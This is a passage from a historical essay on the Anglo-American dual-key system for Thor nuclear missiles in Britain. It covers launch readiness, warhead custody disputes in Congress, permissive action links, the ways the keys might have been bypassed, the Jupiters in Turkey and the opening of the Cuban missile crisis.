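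Holding the countdown partway would have given the leaders more time to talk. If setting up the call took ten minutes, they would have needed more than 25 minutes' warning to talk at all before starting a full 15-minute countdown. With the missiles held eight minutes from launch, they would have needed more than 18 minutes' warning, and with the missiles held two minutes from launch, more than 12. A four-minute warning would still have been too short for a conversation. With the missiles held two minutes from launch, it would have left two minutes, which might have been enough to send an order that the leaders had already agreed.

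Liquid oxygen made the later hold hard to keep up. Thor's designers meant the missile to stay fuelled for only two hours, after which the extreme cold of the oxygen froze various components. The crew then had to unload the propellant and let the missile recover for six hours. Each missile could therefore spend only two hours out of every eight at the two-minute hold, so the RAF could keep only 15 of its 60 missiles there at once. Twigge and Scott found two further problems in the Air Ministry's papers. So much oxygen would boil away that the force would need 70 times its usual supply, and safety regulations did not allow crews to fuel a fully armed missile.

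The kerosene may have caused even more trouble. It was corrosive, and Britain had no facilities for cleaning it out of the tanks. According to the Harrington Museum, crews could put kerosene in the missile only if a real launch was imminent, so in exercises they often loaded the liquid oxygen but sent the kerosene into a road tanker. The six-hour recovery seems to cover the frozen components and not the dirty tanks. If so, a missile that stood down after waiting with both propellants aboard could have been out of action for much longer.

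A hold also raised the question of who could order it. In September 1959 the Labour MP William Warbey asked how far British commanders could bring the missiles to fifteen minutes' readiness without instructions from the two governments. According to Hansard, Sandys replied that the question seemed to rest on a misunderstanding and that he had nothing useful to add to earlier statements. He could have given a clearer answer. The 1958 agreement covered only the decision to launch, so its wording left a British commander free to ready the missiles, as the head of Bomber Command did in October 1962.

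The holds affected the two vetoes differently. If the British key began the countdown, the RAF officer had to turn it before the missile could reach either hold, and therefore before the two leaders had decided anything. The American key would still be at "Peace" at both holds. Britain's veto would then have depended on the RAF crew refusing to resume the countdown. This was still a physical veto, because the crew operated the console, but it no longer involved the key.

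### What the RAF could not do alone in 1959

An RAF crew launched a Thor for the first time on 16 April 1959, from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. At a Pentagon briefing on 12 May, the RAF and the US Air Force agreed in private that the RAF could not yet launch one by itself. Swihart's *Operational Status of THORS* (1959), a State Department official's account from the same day, reports that American personnel, British personnel and the contractors could launch the missiles together, but "the British could not do this alone".

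The RAF delegation, under an Air Vice Marshal Tuthill, had come to discuss a joint statement that the missiles were operational, and explained why it found such a statement difficult. The delegation did not have up-to-date manuals for firing the missiles, partly because American security officers were slow to release them, and it had no experience of aiming a Thor at its target. It also lacked the latest American survey of the launch sites' exact positions. A missile with inertial guidance works out its course from its starting position, so an error in the survey would send it off target. According to the Harrington Museum, a US Air Force squadron had surveyed the inside of the sites in the Feltwell and Hemswell complexes, the first two that the RAF received.

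The British did not have a full record of what the Americans had taught British personnel, though they could ask each man. They were just as uncertain about the warheads. They wanted to rehearse with dummy warheads, but first they needed to know "who literally does what to what".

Swihart's memorandum is good evidence on this point, although it is one account of one meeting, written by a diplomat rather than a missile engineer. Neither side had any reason to make the RAF look less capable than it was, and the officers admitted the problem while they were looking for a way to play it down. Sandys hoped to make a statement to Parliament in July, and Tuthill was going to recommend one that would give "an optimistic impression".

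The gaps in training and data gave the United States another form of control besides its key. In the spring of 1959 it could have prevented a launch by telling its technicians and the Douglas Aircraft Company's staff to stay away. The Americans do not seem to have wanted this power. They agreed to speed up the release of the manuals and to correct the training records, and they were about to issue a handbook on targeting. When the British asked how long a missile could stay pressurized and ready to launch, the Americans said they did not know either. Much of the RAF's dependence came from the rush to deploy a missile that was still in development.

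This kind of control also weakened over time. The Harrington Museum records that the squadrons for the first two bases had received adequate but incomplete training, so American teams came to Britain to finish it. The rest of the force completed its training in the United States in January 1960, and about 50 RAF non-commissioned officers qualified as instructors to teach their successors. SAC had already handed over the first squadron in June 1959, only six weeks after the Pentagon meeting, but the two governments waited until 11 December to declare the missiles operational, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. In May 1961 the RAF took over responsibility for the training.

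The United States could not take back the training it had given the RAF, but the RAF still needed American spare parts and had no other supplier. All the parts came through a depot in California, where a computer reordered stock automatically, and an urgent part could reach a launch site within 50 hours. If Washington had stopped deliveries, more missiles would have broken down each month. But the missiles that were ready that day could still have flown, so control over spare parts was no substitute for the American officer's key.

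## How fitting the warheads weakened American custody

The first plans for Thor kept the warheads in American stores away from the missiles. To launch a nuclear weapon, the RAF would have needed American custodians to bring out a warhead and fit it, as well as the American officer's key. In May 1960 the two governments gave up those plans to save time. From then on the warheads were kept on the British missiles, and the United States relied mainly on one officer and his key to keep custody of them.

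### Three places to keep a warhead

Under the Pentagon's working test for custody, Americans had to control a weapon closely enough that nobody could obtain it without authority except by "an act of force", according to its internal *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978). Thor's warheads could arguably have passed this test in any of three places, but an intruder would have needed far more force in some than in others.

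Twigge and Scott take the launch times from the record of a November 1959 meeting between the minister of defence and the secretary of state for air. The table compares them with the 24 hours' warning that British intelligence expected. The last column is an inference from the tasks that SAC gave its custodians.

| Where the warheads were | Time to launch | Compared with 24 hours' warning | What the RAF needed from the Americans |
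|---|---|---|---|
| Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk | 57 hours | 33 hours too slow | Release from the store, delivery, fitting and the key |
| The four main Thor bases | 24 hours | No margin at all | Release from the store, delivery to the satellite sites, fitting and the key |
| On the missiles | 15 minutes | Nearly 24 hours to spare | The key |

Storing the warheads at the main bases would still have cost a day, presumably because most of the missiles stood at satellite airfields.

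With separate storage, the president would have had to release the warheads a day or more before anyone could fire them, and Thor could not have been used unless he did. Once the warheads were on the missiles, his only remaining decision was whether to launch. Separate storage would also have made it much harder to bypass the Americans. To use a warhead from Lakenheath, the RAF would have had to break into a guarded store, carry the warhead to a missile and fit it without American technicians. After 1960 none of these steps was necessary, because the warheads were already fitted.

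Britain's veto did not change, since the RAF still ran the countdown and held its key. Fitting the warheads therefore shifted the balance of control towards Britain, although the British officials whom Twigge and Scott quote argued only about readiness.

### Why the RAF wanted the warheads fitted

In January 1960 the secretary of state for air told the minister of defence that the Joint Intelligence Committee expected the government to get only "24 hours strategic warning" of a heavy Soviet attack. On that estimate, he wrote, Thor without its warheads fitted "would be largely valueless".

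The timings supported him. If the warheads had been at Lakenheath, the first bombs would have fallen before the work was half done. Even with the warheads at the main bases, ministers would have had to order the work as soon as the intelligence arrived, and each hour of Cabinet discussion would have delayed the missiles by an hour. Ministers would also have been sending nuclear warheads along the roads of eastern England just when they wanted to avoid notice.

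But the estimate showed only that 24 hours was too slow, not that the RAF needed to launch in fifteen minutes. Twigge and Scott mention no option in between, such as a small store at each launch site. The RAF wanted the faster time because intelligence might give no warning at all. The Air Ministry argued in March 1960 that "the operational readiness of the weapons system demands that the warhead should be fitted". In July a Bomber Command directive required the force to be able "to react within tactical warning at all times".

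The Americans had their own reason to hurry. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first secretary of the US Air Force, learned at briefings in Britain how long Thor would take to launch. He was unhappy with the figures and threatened to raise them in Congress. The administration soon found that other senators were demanding tighter custody. It could not easily satisfy both sides, because the quickest way to shorten the launch time was to take the warheads out of the stores.

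The main argument on the other side was safety, because officials worried that lightning might strike a missile and set off its warhead. Sir Richard Powell of the Ministry of Defence discussed this with Thomas Gates of the Pentagon in August 1959, and the record of their meeting describes the risk as "so remote as to justify disregarding it". The concern still delayed the decision, understandably, since the warheads were to stand on airfields in the English countryside.

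### What the Pentagon had told Congress

When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act in 1958, it relied on Pentagon testimony that the United States would keep the nuclear components of its weapons in its own custody, "separate from the carrying vehicle" (the aircraft or missile). Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the law, repeated such assurances to the rest of Congress. They also added a safeguard that gave Congress sixty days to veto any new military agreement on atomic cooperation.

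The committee's complaint was therefore partly about its own reputation. James Ramey, its executive director, explained in a 1960 paper for political scientists, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, that Congress had made the committee a kind of guarantor. Its members vouched for what the executive branch would do, and had to find out whether it was doing so.

The law required the Pentagon to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", including about matters still under discussion. But Ramey wrote that the Pentagon reported only what it considered significant, and only after it had decided. The committee had to ask before anyone officially told it about the two-key system for Thor and Jupiter, a similar American missile going to Italy and Turkey.

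The public learned about the two-key system at around the same time. In February 1960 reporters toured a Thor base in England, and *U.S. News & World Report* published an article about its missiles. In August *Time* published "Key to Existence". Press photographs showed the two-key system and an American major with his key at the launch panel, yet the Pentagon classified the system as secret until the committee made inquiries. Ramey suspected a deliberate campaign to make the two keys popular. He was not neutral, as the committee's senior official, but after this publicity the Pentagon could hardly claim that it had kept the information from the committee for security reasons.

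The Pentagon wrote to the committee in September 1960 about "a significant change in procedures at the Thor sites", according to an internal State Department memorandum of February 1961. The memorandum does not describe the change, but it was very probably the fitting of the warheads. If so, the committee received formal notice about four months after the decision.

### Anderson's letter

Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, the committee's chairman, wrote to the secretary of state, Christian Herter, on 16 May 1960, the month the two governments decided to fit the warheads. He also wrote to the secretary of defense. The law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, and the administration maintained that the warheads remained in exclusive American custody. Anderson found that claim hard to understand when the warhead had become part of a weapon under another country's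 operational control and "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

He then argued that if one of the two keys gave the United States exclusive custody, as the administration claimed, the ally with the other key "likewise can claim exclusive custody". Two countries cannot both have exclusive custody of the same warhead, so one key could not be enough, and at best they shared custody.

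Ramey came to the same conclusion, writing that "at the most" the United States had joint custody or joint possession of such weapons. He accepted that there might be good technical and military reasons for the change, but thought the executive should have disclosed and discussed it, preferably in public, before acting.

Anderson was surely right about physical possession, which is part of custody. The warhead was on a missile that Britain owned, at an RAF station, and British airmen worked on that missile every day. Anderson's argument was somewhat weaker on control, because the two keys were not interchangeable and Britain could not have used its key to arm anything.

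Anderson offered to make it legal to keep the warheads on the missiles if the administration would admit that this was joint possession. He drafted a bill that would have permitted joint possession with an ally, provided that Congress approved each arrangement. It would also have allowed the Pentagon to transfer weapons to allies outright once war broke out or the president publicly declared a national emergency. The administration refused, and in December 1960 it told the committee that a law on joint possession would limit American freedom of action.

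### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon had been developing its argument for a year, mainly for a different weapon. In June 1959 the Department of Defense (1959) asked the State Department to support a plan to put Genie, an American nuclear rocket for shooting down bombers, on RAF fighters. It argued in its letter that air defence weapons must be "constantly ready for instant employment", so the rockets had to be on the aircraft before an attack. Pilots might have to fire them before the president could lawfully transfer them to Britain. The Pentagon proposed to solve this with "the concept of control without physical custody". In October Herter (1959) and the secretary of defense recommended the plan to Eisenhower and offered to inform the Joint Committee whenever the president thought it appropriate.

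The committee heard evidence on the plan in February 1960. Representative Chet Holifield, who was presiding, was willing to accept that an American guarding an armed British fighter on the ground had nearly as much custody as a soldier guarding a bunker. But he thought that the United States gave up the weapon once the plane took off, and that the president had no power to allow this before hostilities began. Thor would have passed Holifield's test more easily than Genie, because the missile could not leave the ground until the American turned his key.

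For other weapons, Pentagon policy required an American custodian to keep at least one essential component apart from the weapon unless this would seriously harm readiness, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). With Honest John, a short-range rocket, the custodian kept the plug that armed the warhead. With Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that had to stand ready with its warhead fitted, he kept the plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

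The Pentagon argued that removing a vital part from the weapon would not work for Thor and Jupiter, because putting it back would take too long and repeatedly removing it might make the weapon less safe. It relied instead on several steps before launch that required the American detachment's knowledge and participation. It said that at the last moment, American possession rested on the agreement between the governments and on the custodian's "positive control of the launching". It conceded that the two keys gave the countries joint control of the missile system, but maintained that the American custodian had full possession of the warhead because he could always stop a launch.

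There was a good case for this, because Congress wanted above all to prevent an ally from using an American weapon without American consent, and the key was meant to do that. Warheads kept in storage would have been more secure, but they might have been useless in the only war they were built for. The law was also less clear than Anderson implied. A legal memorandum of January 1960, filed with Ramey's paper, argued that putting Genie on British aircraft might well be an illegal transfer, because control could pass to Britain even if ownership did not. It conceded, though, that the matter was not "an open and shut case either way".

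The Pentagon's argument was weakest where it inferred possession from control. The British officer could also stop any launch, so by the same reasoning he should have had full possession too. Anderson had raised this objection, and the Pentagon never really answered it. Its other arguments were not much stronger. An agreement between governments is a promise, so it provides a political veto rather than a physical one. The American detachment's knowledge mattered less as the RAF learned to do more for itself.

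### Who checked the arrangements

Even the officials in Washington who had to defend the arrangements knew little about them. In the summer of 1960 the State Department sent an officer, John Millar, to look at the places in Europe where American custodians kept nuclear weapons for allied forces. He also planned to contact the 7th Air Division in Britain. General Lauris Norstad, then Supreme Allied Commander Europe, objected, and the department gave way.

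The letters are in the State Department's *John Millar's Trip to Visit NATO Atomic Stockpile Sites* (1960). Raymond Thurston, a diplomat at Norstad's headquarters, argued that only the military could know what was happening day to day, so the department should not take on a responsibility it could not carry out. Livingston Merchant, a senior official in Washington, answered Norstad's objections by saying that the department had to judge for itself whether the arrangements were legal. He complained that the armed services in Washington often seemed content to leave the details to commanders in the field.

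The State Department did not receive the technical agreements on custody until 30 January 1961. By then it had assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO forces. In February, its officials warned that they should expect the military to keep pressing for greater readiness, and that the rules on custody would erode unless civilians inspected the sites. They wrote that once people accepted that a warhead could sit on an allied missile, nobody could judge a particular arrangement without seeing it.

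### The committee's inspection

In November and December 1960, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee, led by Holifield, visited fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Its report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961.

The members wrote that there was "serious doubt" whether American custodians had the possession the law required when warheads were on allied aircraft or missiles ready for use. They were more definite that putting weapons on alert in this way went against what Congress had intended and what defense officials had told it in 1958. They also wrote that the Pentagon had failed to keep the committee informed, and that waiting to be asked did not comply with the law.

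They asked the administration either to stop sharing possession with allies or to propose a change in the law and let Congress debate it. They also wanted agreements between governments, rather than arrangements between the armed services, to set the basic rules of custody. And they recommended fitting every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from being armed without a code held elsewhere.

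Kennedy was receptive. The National Security Archive records that he wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume the shipments, according to the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

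The legal dispute ended less clearly. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*, Taylor said the executive accepted Congress's view that the president could not transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses. But the executive had always denied that a two-key missile involved a transfer, so this concession did not settle the dispute over Thor.

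Holifield remained dissatisfied. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) in September 1962, he told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to succeed Norstad, that the inspectors had found technical custody but very little real custody, "just a token custody on our part". He pointed out that the Act used the words "transfer" and "possession" but never defined "custody". He granted that the executive could make an argument for missiles, because the United States still possessed the warhead even if the ally had the rest, but he thought the case much worse for armed aircraft waiting on a runway.

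### A lock with the code somewhere else

The idea for the lock came from the same inspection. The committee had asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into such devices in 1960. Holifield recalled that during the tour Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. They were thinking of countries with unstable governments or strong Communist parties, where rebel officers might seize a weapon in what Holifield called a "Colonel's Revolt". After the tour, the members took the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the warheads, and its laboratories began work on it.

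According to The President and the Bomb's *atomic stockpiles memorandum*, State Department officials were also attracted by an electronic lock that could be released from a distance, "possibly by the president himself", but regretted that the technology was some years away.

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had explained the options to him a week earlier. A lock might serve four purposes, each harder to achieve than the one before:

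- to stop a deranged individual from using a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing precautions already partly achieved the first aim, and that the available lock would probably achieve the rest and deter unauthorized use by troops. He did not think the lock could fully achieve the last aim, because someone with a stolen weapon and enough time might get past it. Fully achieving that aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tampered with it.

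For warheads on longer-range missiles and for most bombs, the lock was an electromechanical device that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this device would get a combination lock over the arming-plug socket. Crews with short-range rockets would keep their arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

The lock eased the conflict between readiness and control that had driven the decision on Thor. Before it existed, the Americans could either store a warhead elsewhere to keep it secure or fit it to the missile to keep it ready. With a lock, they could leave the warhead on the missile and store the unlocking number elsewhere. They could send the number as fast as a launch order, whereas a warhead from Lakenheath had to go by road. Wiesner argued that the system could work wherever commanders could already send a launch code.

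At a Thor site, the lock would have prevented the RAF from arming the warhead by taking the American officer's key, since he would not have known the number until his superiors sent it. It would also have prevented him and the RAF crew from launching together without a presidential order, which they could do when he needed only a key. They would have had to wait for SAC's headquarters to send the number. The lock would not have strengthened Britain's veto, which still depended on the RAF crew and the British key.

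All this depended on where the Americans kept the number. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian with the unit. If the custodian held it, the weapon would "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". For Thor, an officer would then have held both the number and a key, and anyone who could force him to give up one could probably have forced him to give up the other.

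Keeping a lock's code further from the weapon created a different danger. Lemnitzer told the committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be unable to use their weapons because the enemy had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield shared his concern. The committee had wanted the locks as protection against seizure by foreigners, and it now objected to Kennedy's plan to put them on weapons in purely American hands, including those on American ships. This was something of a retreat, since the committee had recommended locks for all the weapons in NATO Europe only the year before.

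Twigge and Scott confirm that the Americans never put these locks on Thor. Kennedy's order covered weapons assigned to NATO commands, but Thor came under Bomber Command and SAC, and neither he nor Wiesner mentioned it. The timetable would probably have ruled out fitting the locks anyway. Wiesner had given Kennedy five programmes to choose from. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert, and would have been complete by June 1963. The earliest programme to include weapons for British forces based in Britain would have taken until December 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost about $23 million and was due to finish in August 1964. The last Thor warheads left Britain in September 1963, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

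## Could either key have been bypassed?

Once the warheads were on the missiles, the American veto at each site depended on one officer, his key and the switch it turned, while an RAF crew backed the British veto. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in the launch. They think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles alone in a crisis, though they found no suggestion that any crew considered it.

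### One American at each site

This argument depends more on the people at each site than on the locks. According to Wing Commander Colin Cummings's paper on Thor in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 26* (2001), each site had five crews of eleven men. Three RAF policemen with a Land Rover and a radio guarded the missiles, and dog handlers joined them at night. An American officer who wanted to launch without British consent would have had to get the RAF officer's key, start the countdown, and keep everyone else away from the console for about fifteen minutes, because the crew could halt the countdown from there.

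To launch without American consent, an RAF crew would have had to overcome only one American officer. Firing all 60 missiles would have required overcoming only about twenty, one at each site. The American key both armed the warhead and allowed the launch, so anyone who bypassed it would have defeated both safeguards.

The quality of the locks therefore mattered much more to the United States than to Britain. The British lock may have been no stronger than the American one, but an American who forced it would still have been alone among an RAF crew.

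Twigge and Scott's conclusion is less certain for 1959. That spring the RAF could not launch a Thor without American help, so the first sites had many Americans who understood the missile. A group of them might have managed a countdown alone. But the warheads were to stay in storage under the plans of the time, so the group would also have had to bring one to an RAF airfield and fit it with RAF police present. Twigge and Scott themselves think someone might have bypassed the two keys, especially in the first years.

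A larger American force could have stormed a launch site and overpowered the RAF crew. Britain's remaining protection would have been the rest of its armed forces and the American wish to keep an ally. By 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 nuclear warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, so the president also had little reason to fight the RAF for 60 more. Britain had a somewhat better motive for bypassing the Americans, since it might have wanted to retaliate when they did not. But it could have done so with its own bombs, carried by V-bombers.

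### How good is the evidence?

In 1960 an RAF launch control officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, the slot for the authentication officer's key. Twigge and Scott learned this from a letter by Squadron Leader Colin Burch. Staff from the Douglas Aircraft Company and the US Air Force immediately began correcting the fault in all the missiles, and both governments played down the incident.

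This is the most important evidence against the American lock, and there is little of it. Burch was writing to historians decades later, and Twigge and Scott cite no document from 1960 to support him. They give neither the site nor the month, which matters because the two governments decided to fit the warheads only in May 1960, so the missile may not have had a live warhead to arm. Still, the story is probably true in outline, because it is specific and rather embarrassing for the RAF. If so, until the repair a man could accidentally operate the switch on which the Pentagon based its claim to full possession of the warhead.

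Cummings tells a similar story. An American officer failed to appear for a countdown on which the RAF crew was being rated, so his RAF counterpart used an ordinary tool in place of the American key and completed the cycle. Cummings gives no date, place or source. He joined the RAF as a supply officer in 1963, the year Thor left service, so he probably heard the story from others. It may be a garbled version of Burch's, since both involve an RAF officer and the American keyway.

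If the episode did happen, its significance depends on the date. Before the 1960 repair, it would add little to what Burch reported. After the repair, it would mean that engineers had fixed the accidental fault but left a lock that was easy to force. Either way, it would not prove that the RAF could have armed a live warhead, because this was an exercise and Cummings does not say what the missile was carrying. It is more worrying that the crew apparently carried on without the American.

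George Stalker, the former launch control officer who described the countdown to Twigge and Scott, also wrote to them that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played". They think the purpose was constructive, plausibly so, because the RAF had Thor squadrons test each other's security by breaking into their sites. Stalker's remark is good evidence that officers thought about how to bypass the dual key, but much weaker evidence that they found a way, since Twigge and Scott report no method from him that worked.

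The only evidence written down at the time is a record of the British minister of defence's visit to the United States in September 1962. Britain learned that "a particular combination of accidents" could once have launched "many American missiles" simultaneously. The words Twigge and Scott quote do not name the missile, although they mention this straight after the 1960 fault, which makes it sound like a warning about Thor. Britain owned the Thors, and each crew controlled only three, so launching many at once would have required the same accidents at several airfields. An American missile force with more weapons under each crew would fit the description better.

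The warning confirms that accidental launch was a real engineering problem in this period. Twigge and Scott conclude that the problem appears to have been eliminated for Thor by the time of the Cuban crisis. They are right to say "appears", because they cite no test of the repaired missiles.

### Five ways past a lock

The keyway stories concern the equipment, but a lock can also fail because of the people who use it. The table separates five kinds of failure, and its last column is a judgement based on how the sites worked.

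| Failure | What happens | Veto more at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment fault | The lock opens although nobody meant to open it | American |
| Deception | A key holder obeys a false order | Either |
| Coercion | Someone forces a key holder to turn his key or give it up | American |
| Seizure | The host country's forces take the weapon | American |
| Collusion | Both key holders agree to launch without orders | Both at once |

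A fault in the American switch could not launch a Thor by itself. Someone still had to start the countdown, and the warhead received its final arming signal only in flight. A fault on the British side might have started a countdown, but the crew would have had several minutes to notice the missile being raised and halt the sequence. An accidental nuclear launch therefore required at least two faults and a crew that failed to stop the countdown. This assumes the faults were independent, but neither Twigge and Scott nor Cummings describes the wiring, so it is unclear whether a single broken part could have affected both keys.

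Deceiving either key holder would have required a convincing order in that officer's own code. An outsider would have had to forge two messages, one for each officer. Either government would have had an easier task, since it could send its own officer a genuine order and forge only the other. Some American messages may have travelled over British telephone lines, which might have helped a British forger to deliver a message but not to encode it. Thor already had separate British and American channels when, in early 1961, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy study suggested a complete double set of communications networks for American and NATO forces, in case political indecision in an emergency led to a switch in signals.

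The published accounts do not make clear how Thor's codes worked, or whether the American officer could call the 7th Air Division to confirm an order. He seems to have checked it alone. Britain's missile submarines now have a stricter procedure. According to *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), two people handle the prime minister's order at every stage, and two officers on board, neither of them the captain, authenticate it. At a Thor site, two officers also checked orders, but each checked a different order, so neither could catch the other's mistake.

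The American veto was probably most vulnerable to coercion. The authentication officer normally kept his key in a locked safe, which would have stopped anyone from snatching it but not from forcing him to open the safe. He might have raised the alarm over the US Air Force's own communications, but the 7th Air Division could hardly have got help to a remote Lincolnshire airfield within a fifteen-minute countdown. Neither Twigge and Scott nor Cummings says whether he was armed, who else could open the safe, or how soon his headquarters would have noticed his silence. Thor never had a permissive action link, which could have made coercing him pointless.

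The RAF officer was harder to coerce because he was among his own crew. Armed intruders might have overpowered both officers, but they would still have needed someone to run the countdown.

The working test of custody was that getting a weapon without authority should require an act of force. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) notes that the test did not specify how much force. The British government would have needed very little at a Thor site, because its own policemen guarded the missiles.

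Site security did not always keep intruders out. In one of the tests that Cummings describes, the intruders hid in a trailer being moved between sites and climbed out after dark, inside the fence. Another attempt succeeded because a dog handler had stayed in a warm office and let his dog wander off. At Hemswell a police corporal earned a Queen's Commendation for tackling an "armed intruder" who turned out to be an officer from another unit. Real saboteurs who got in this way could have damaged a missile, but they could not easily have launched one. The RAF was better placed to do so, because it already had a trained crew, one of the keys and unrestricted access to the site.

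The Joint Committee's study proposed that American custodians always have their own vehicles for evacuating warheads in an emergency and their own means of destroying the warheads. Neither Twigge and Scott nor Cummings mentions such equipment at Thor sites. Without it, an authentication officer could refuse to turn his key but could do little to stop someone who had overpowered him from working on the warhead.

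The two keys gave no protection if the British and American officers colluded. They worked in the same trailer and shared a rest room, so they could have come to trust each other more than their governments intended. If both had confirmed an order that never arrived, the technicians would probably have had no way of knowing. None of the published accounts describes a third person who checked the messages. The crew might still have grown suspicious, especially if nothing in the news suggested a war, but that would have depended on their judgement rather than on any designed safeguard.

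The Kennedy administration worried about American officers as well as allies. In the spring of 1961, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), a policy review for the president recommended quickly securing deployed weapons against unauthorized use. It also recommended instructing local commanders in Europe not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the president or someone he had empowered. Such an instruction works only if the officer obeys it, and a Thor site relied on two officers obeying their instructions.

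### Why Turkey caused more alarm

From 1961 the United States also deployed fifteen Jupiters in Turkey under a two-key system, and officials in Washington worried about them much more than about Thor. Early in 1959 Henry Owen, a State Department planner, had warned in a memorandum that the United States would find it hard to take the missiles back if irresponsible people came to power in Turkey. He thought the missiles would give Turkey a lasting ability to start a general war by firing in haste or error. Owen was just as doubtful about West Germany, then another possible site.

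The Turkish army seized power in 1960. Later that year, staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy told the State Department that there was a "real threat in Turkey" that the leaders of a coup might take a poorly protected weapon and use it to threaten their rivals or the government. They also feared that citizens of a host country might seize and fire weapons held by American custodians. The staff were troubled by a Turkish general who had said at a cocktail party that NATO should launch a preemptive war.

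Some of this was gossip. The committee's staff said that during the coup General Norstad, the NATO commander, had twice almost ordered all the nuclear weapons out of Turkey. Norstad denied it, saying that his headquarters had only checked that its routine evacuation plans were up to date, and that he had not known about the check. The fear of a coup was still reasonable, since Turkey had just had one.

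The committee's study opposed building the five Jupiter missile sites in Turkey and suggested giving NATO the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. The State Department official who summarized the study saw in it an "apparent assumption" that Britain was the only ally with which the United States could have reliable land-based weapons. But the committee did not completely trust the British arrangement either. It criticized the two-key control of Thor, mainly because it questioned whether American custody was legal, while in Turkey it feared that the wrong people might get hold of the missiles.

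In 1961 Under Secretary of State Chester Bowles wrote to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to make sure that the Turks "could not make effective use" of the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara replied that the Pentagon was introducing the best feasible controls and had set up a group to improve them. He probably meant the two keys, among other measures. The RAF was at least as capable of overpowering an American custodian as the Turkish army was, so the keys alone cannot explain why Thor seemed safer.

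There was reason to trust Britain. It already had nuclear weapons, and nobody expected the RAF to mount a coup. Owen's worry about a change of government also had less force there. The most likely replacement was Labour, which, as Twigge and Scott explain, opposed Thor because it believed the missile was useful only for striking first. A Labour government would have been more likely to send the missiles back than to seize their warheads. But this confidence came from British politics, and another country would not have earned it by installing the same keys.

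Kennedy wanted a safeguard beyond the keys for the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. On 22 October 1962, a few hours before he announced the blockade of Cuba, he asked Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, whether the Joint Chiefs had sent new orders to the Americans at the Turkish sites. According to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, Nitze said the existing orders already forbade a launch without the president's authority, and the Chiefs objected to repeating them. Kennedy insisted because he feared that if the Soviet Union hit the Jupiters in reprisal for an American attack on Cuba, the men there would think a general war had begun and would fire the missiles.

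Within an hour General Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the NATO commander to make sure nobody fired the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy without specific authorization from the president. If the sites came under attack and anyone tried to fire the missiles, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons". The order did not mention Thor, which may have had as much to do with the chain of command as with confidence in the British, since Thor came under SAC and not the NATO commander.

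## What the vetoes were worth in October 1962

Nobody ordered a Thor launch during the Cuban missile crisis, so neither key holder had to refuse one. The crisis is still the one real test of the arrangement, because it showed how much the keys did not control. Within a week the RAF had raised the readiness of missiles that carried American warheads, and the United States was preparing to attack Cuba, which might have led to a Soviet missile attack on Britain. Neither government could stop the other from taking these steps by withholding its key.

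### From the blockade to the first British alert

Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He briefed the British ambassador, Sir David Ormsby-Gore, on the 21st and announced a naval blockade on the evening of the 22nd, when it was midnight in London. He telephoned Macmillan half an hour later. In the British record of the call, The National Archives' *Kennedy & Macmillan talk about Cuba*, he says he has just finished his speech and apologizes for the problems it will bring.

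According to Woolven's *Selected Chronology of the RAF and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, Macmillan told the Cabinet that morning that Kennedy regretted the lack of consultation but had thought it essential to decide quickly. Kennedy had broken no promise, because the Murphy–Dean procedures covered nuclear weapons based in Britain and he was using warships in the Caribbean.

Macmillan had more success resisting the NATO alert that Washington wanted, which in Britain would have meant a royal proclamation and a call-up of reservists. Richards's *Time Is No Longer Our Ally*, drawing on Macmillan's diary, reports that at dinner on 22 October Macmillan told General Norstad, the NATO commander, that Britain would not agree at this stage, and that mobilization had sometimes caused war. Norstad shared his doubts, and by the next afternoon he had persuaded Washington to be "more reasonable". Macmillan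 could refuse because the alert needed a British decision, though Norstad's agreement must have helped.

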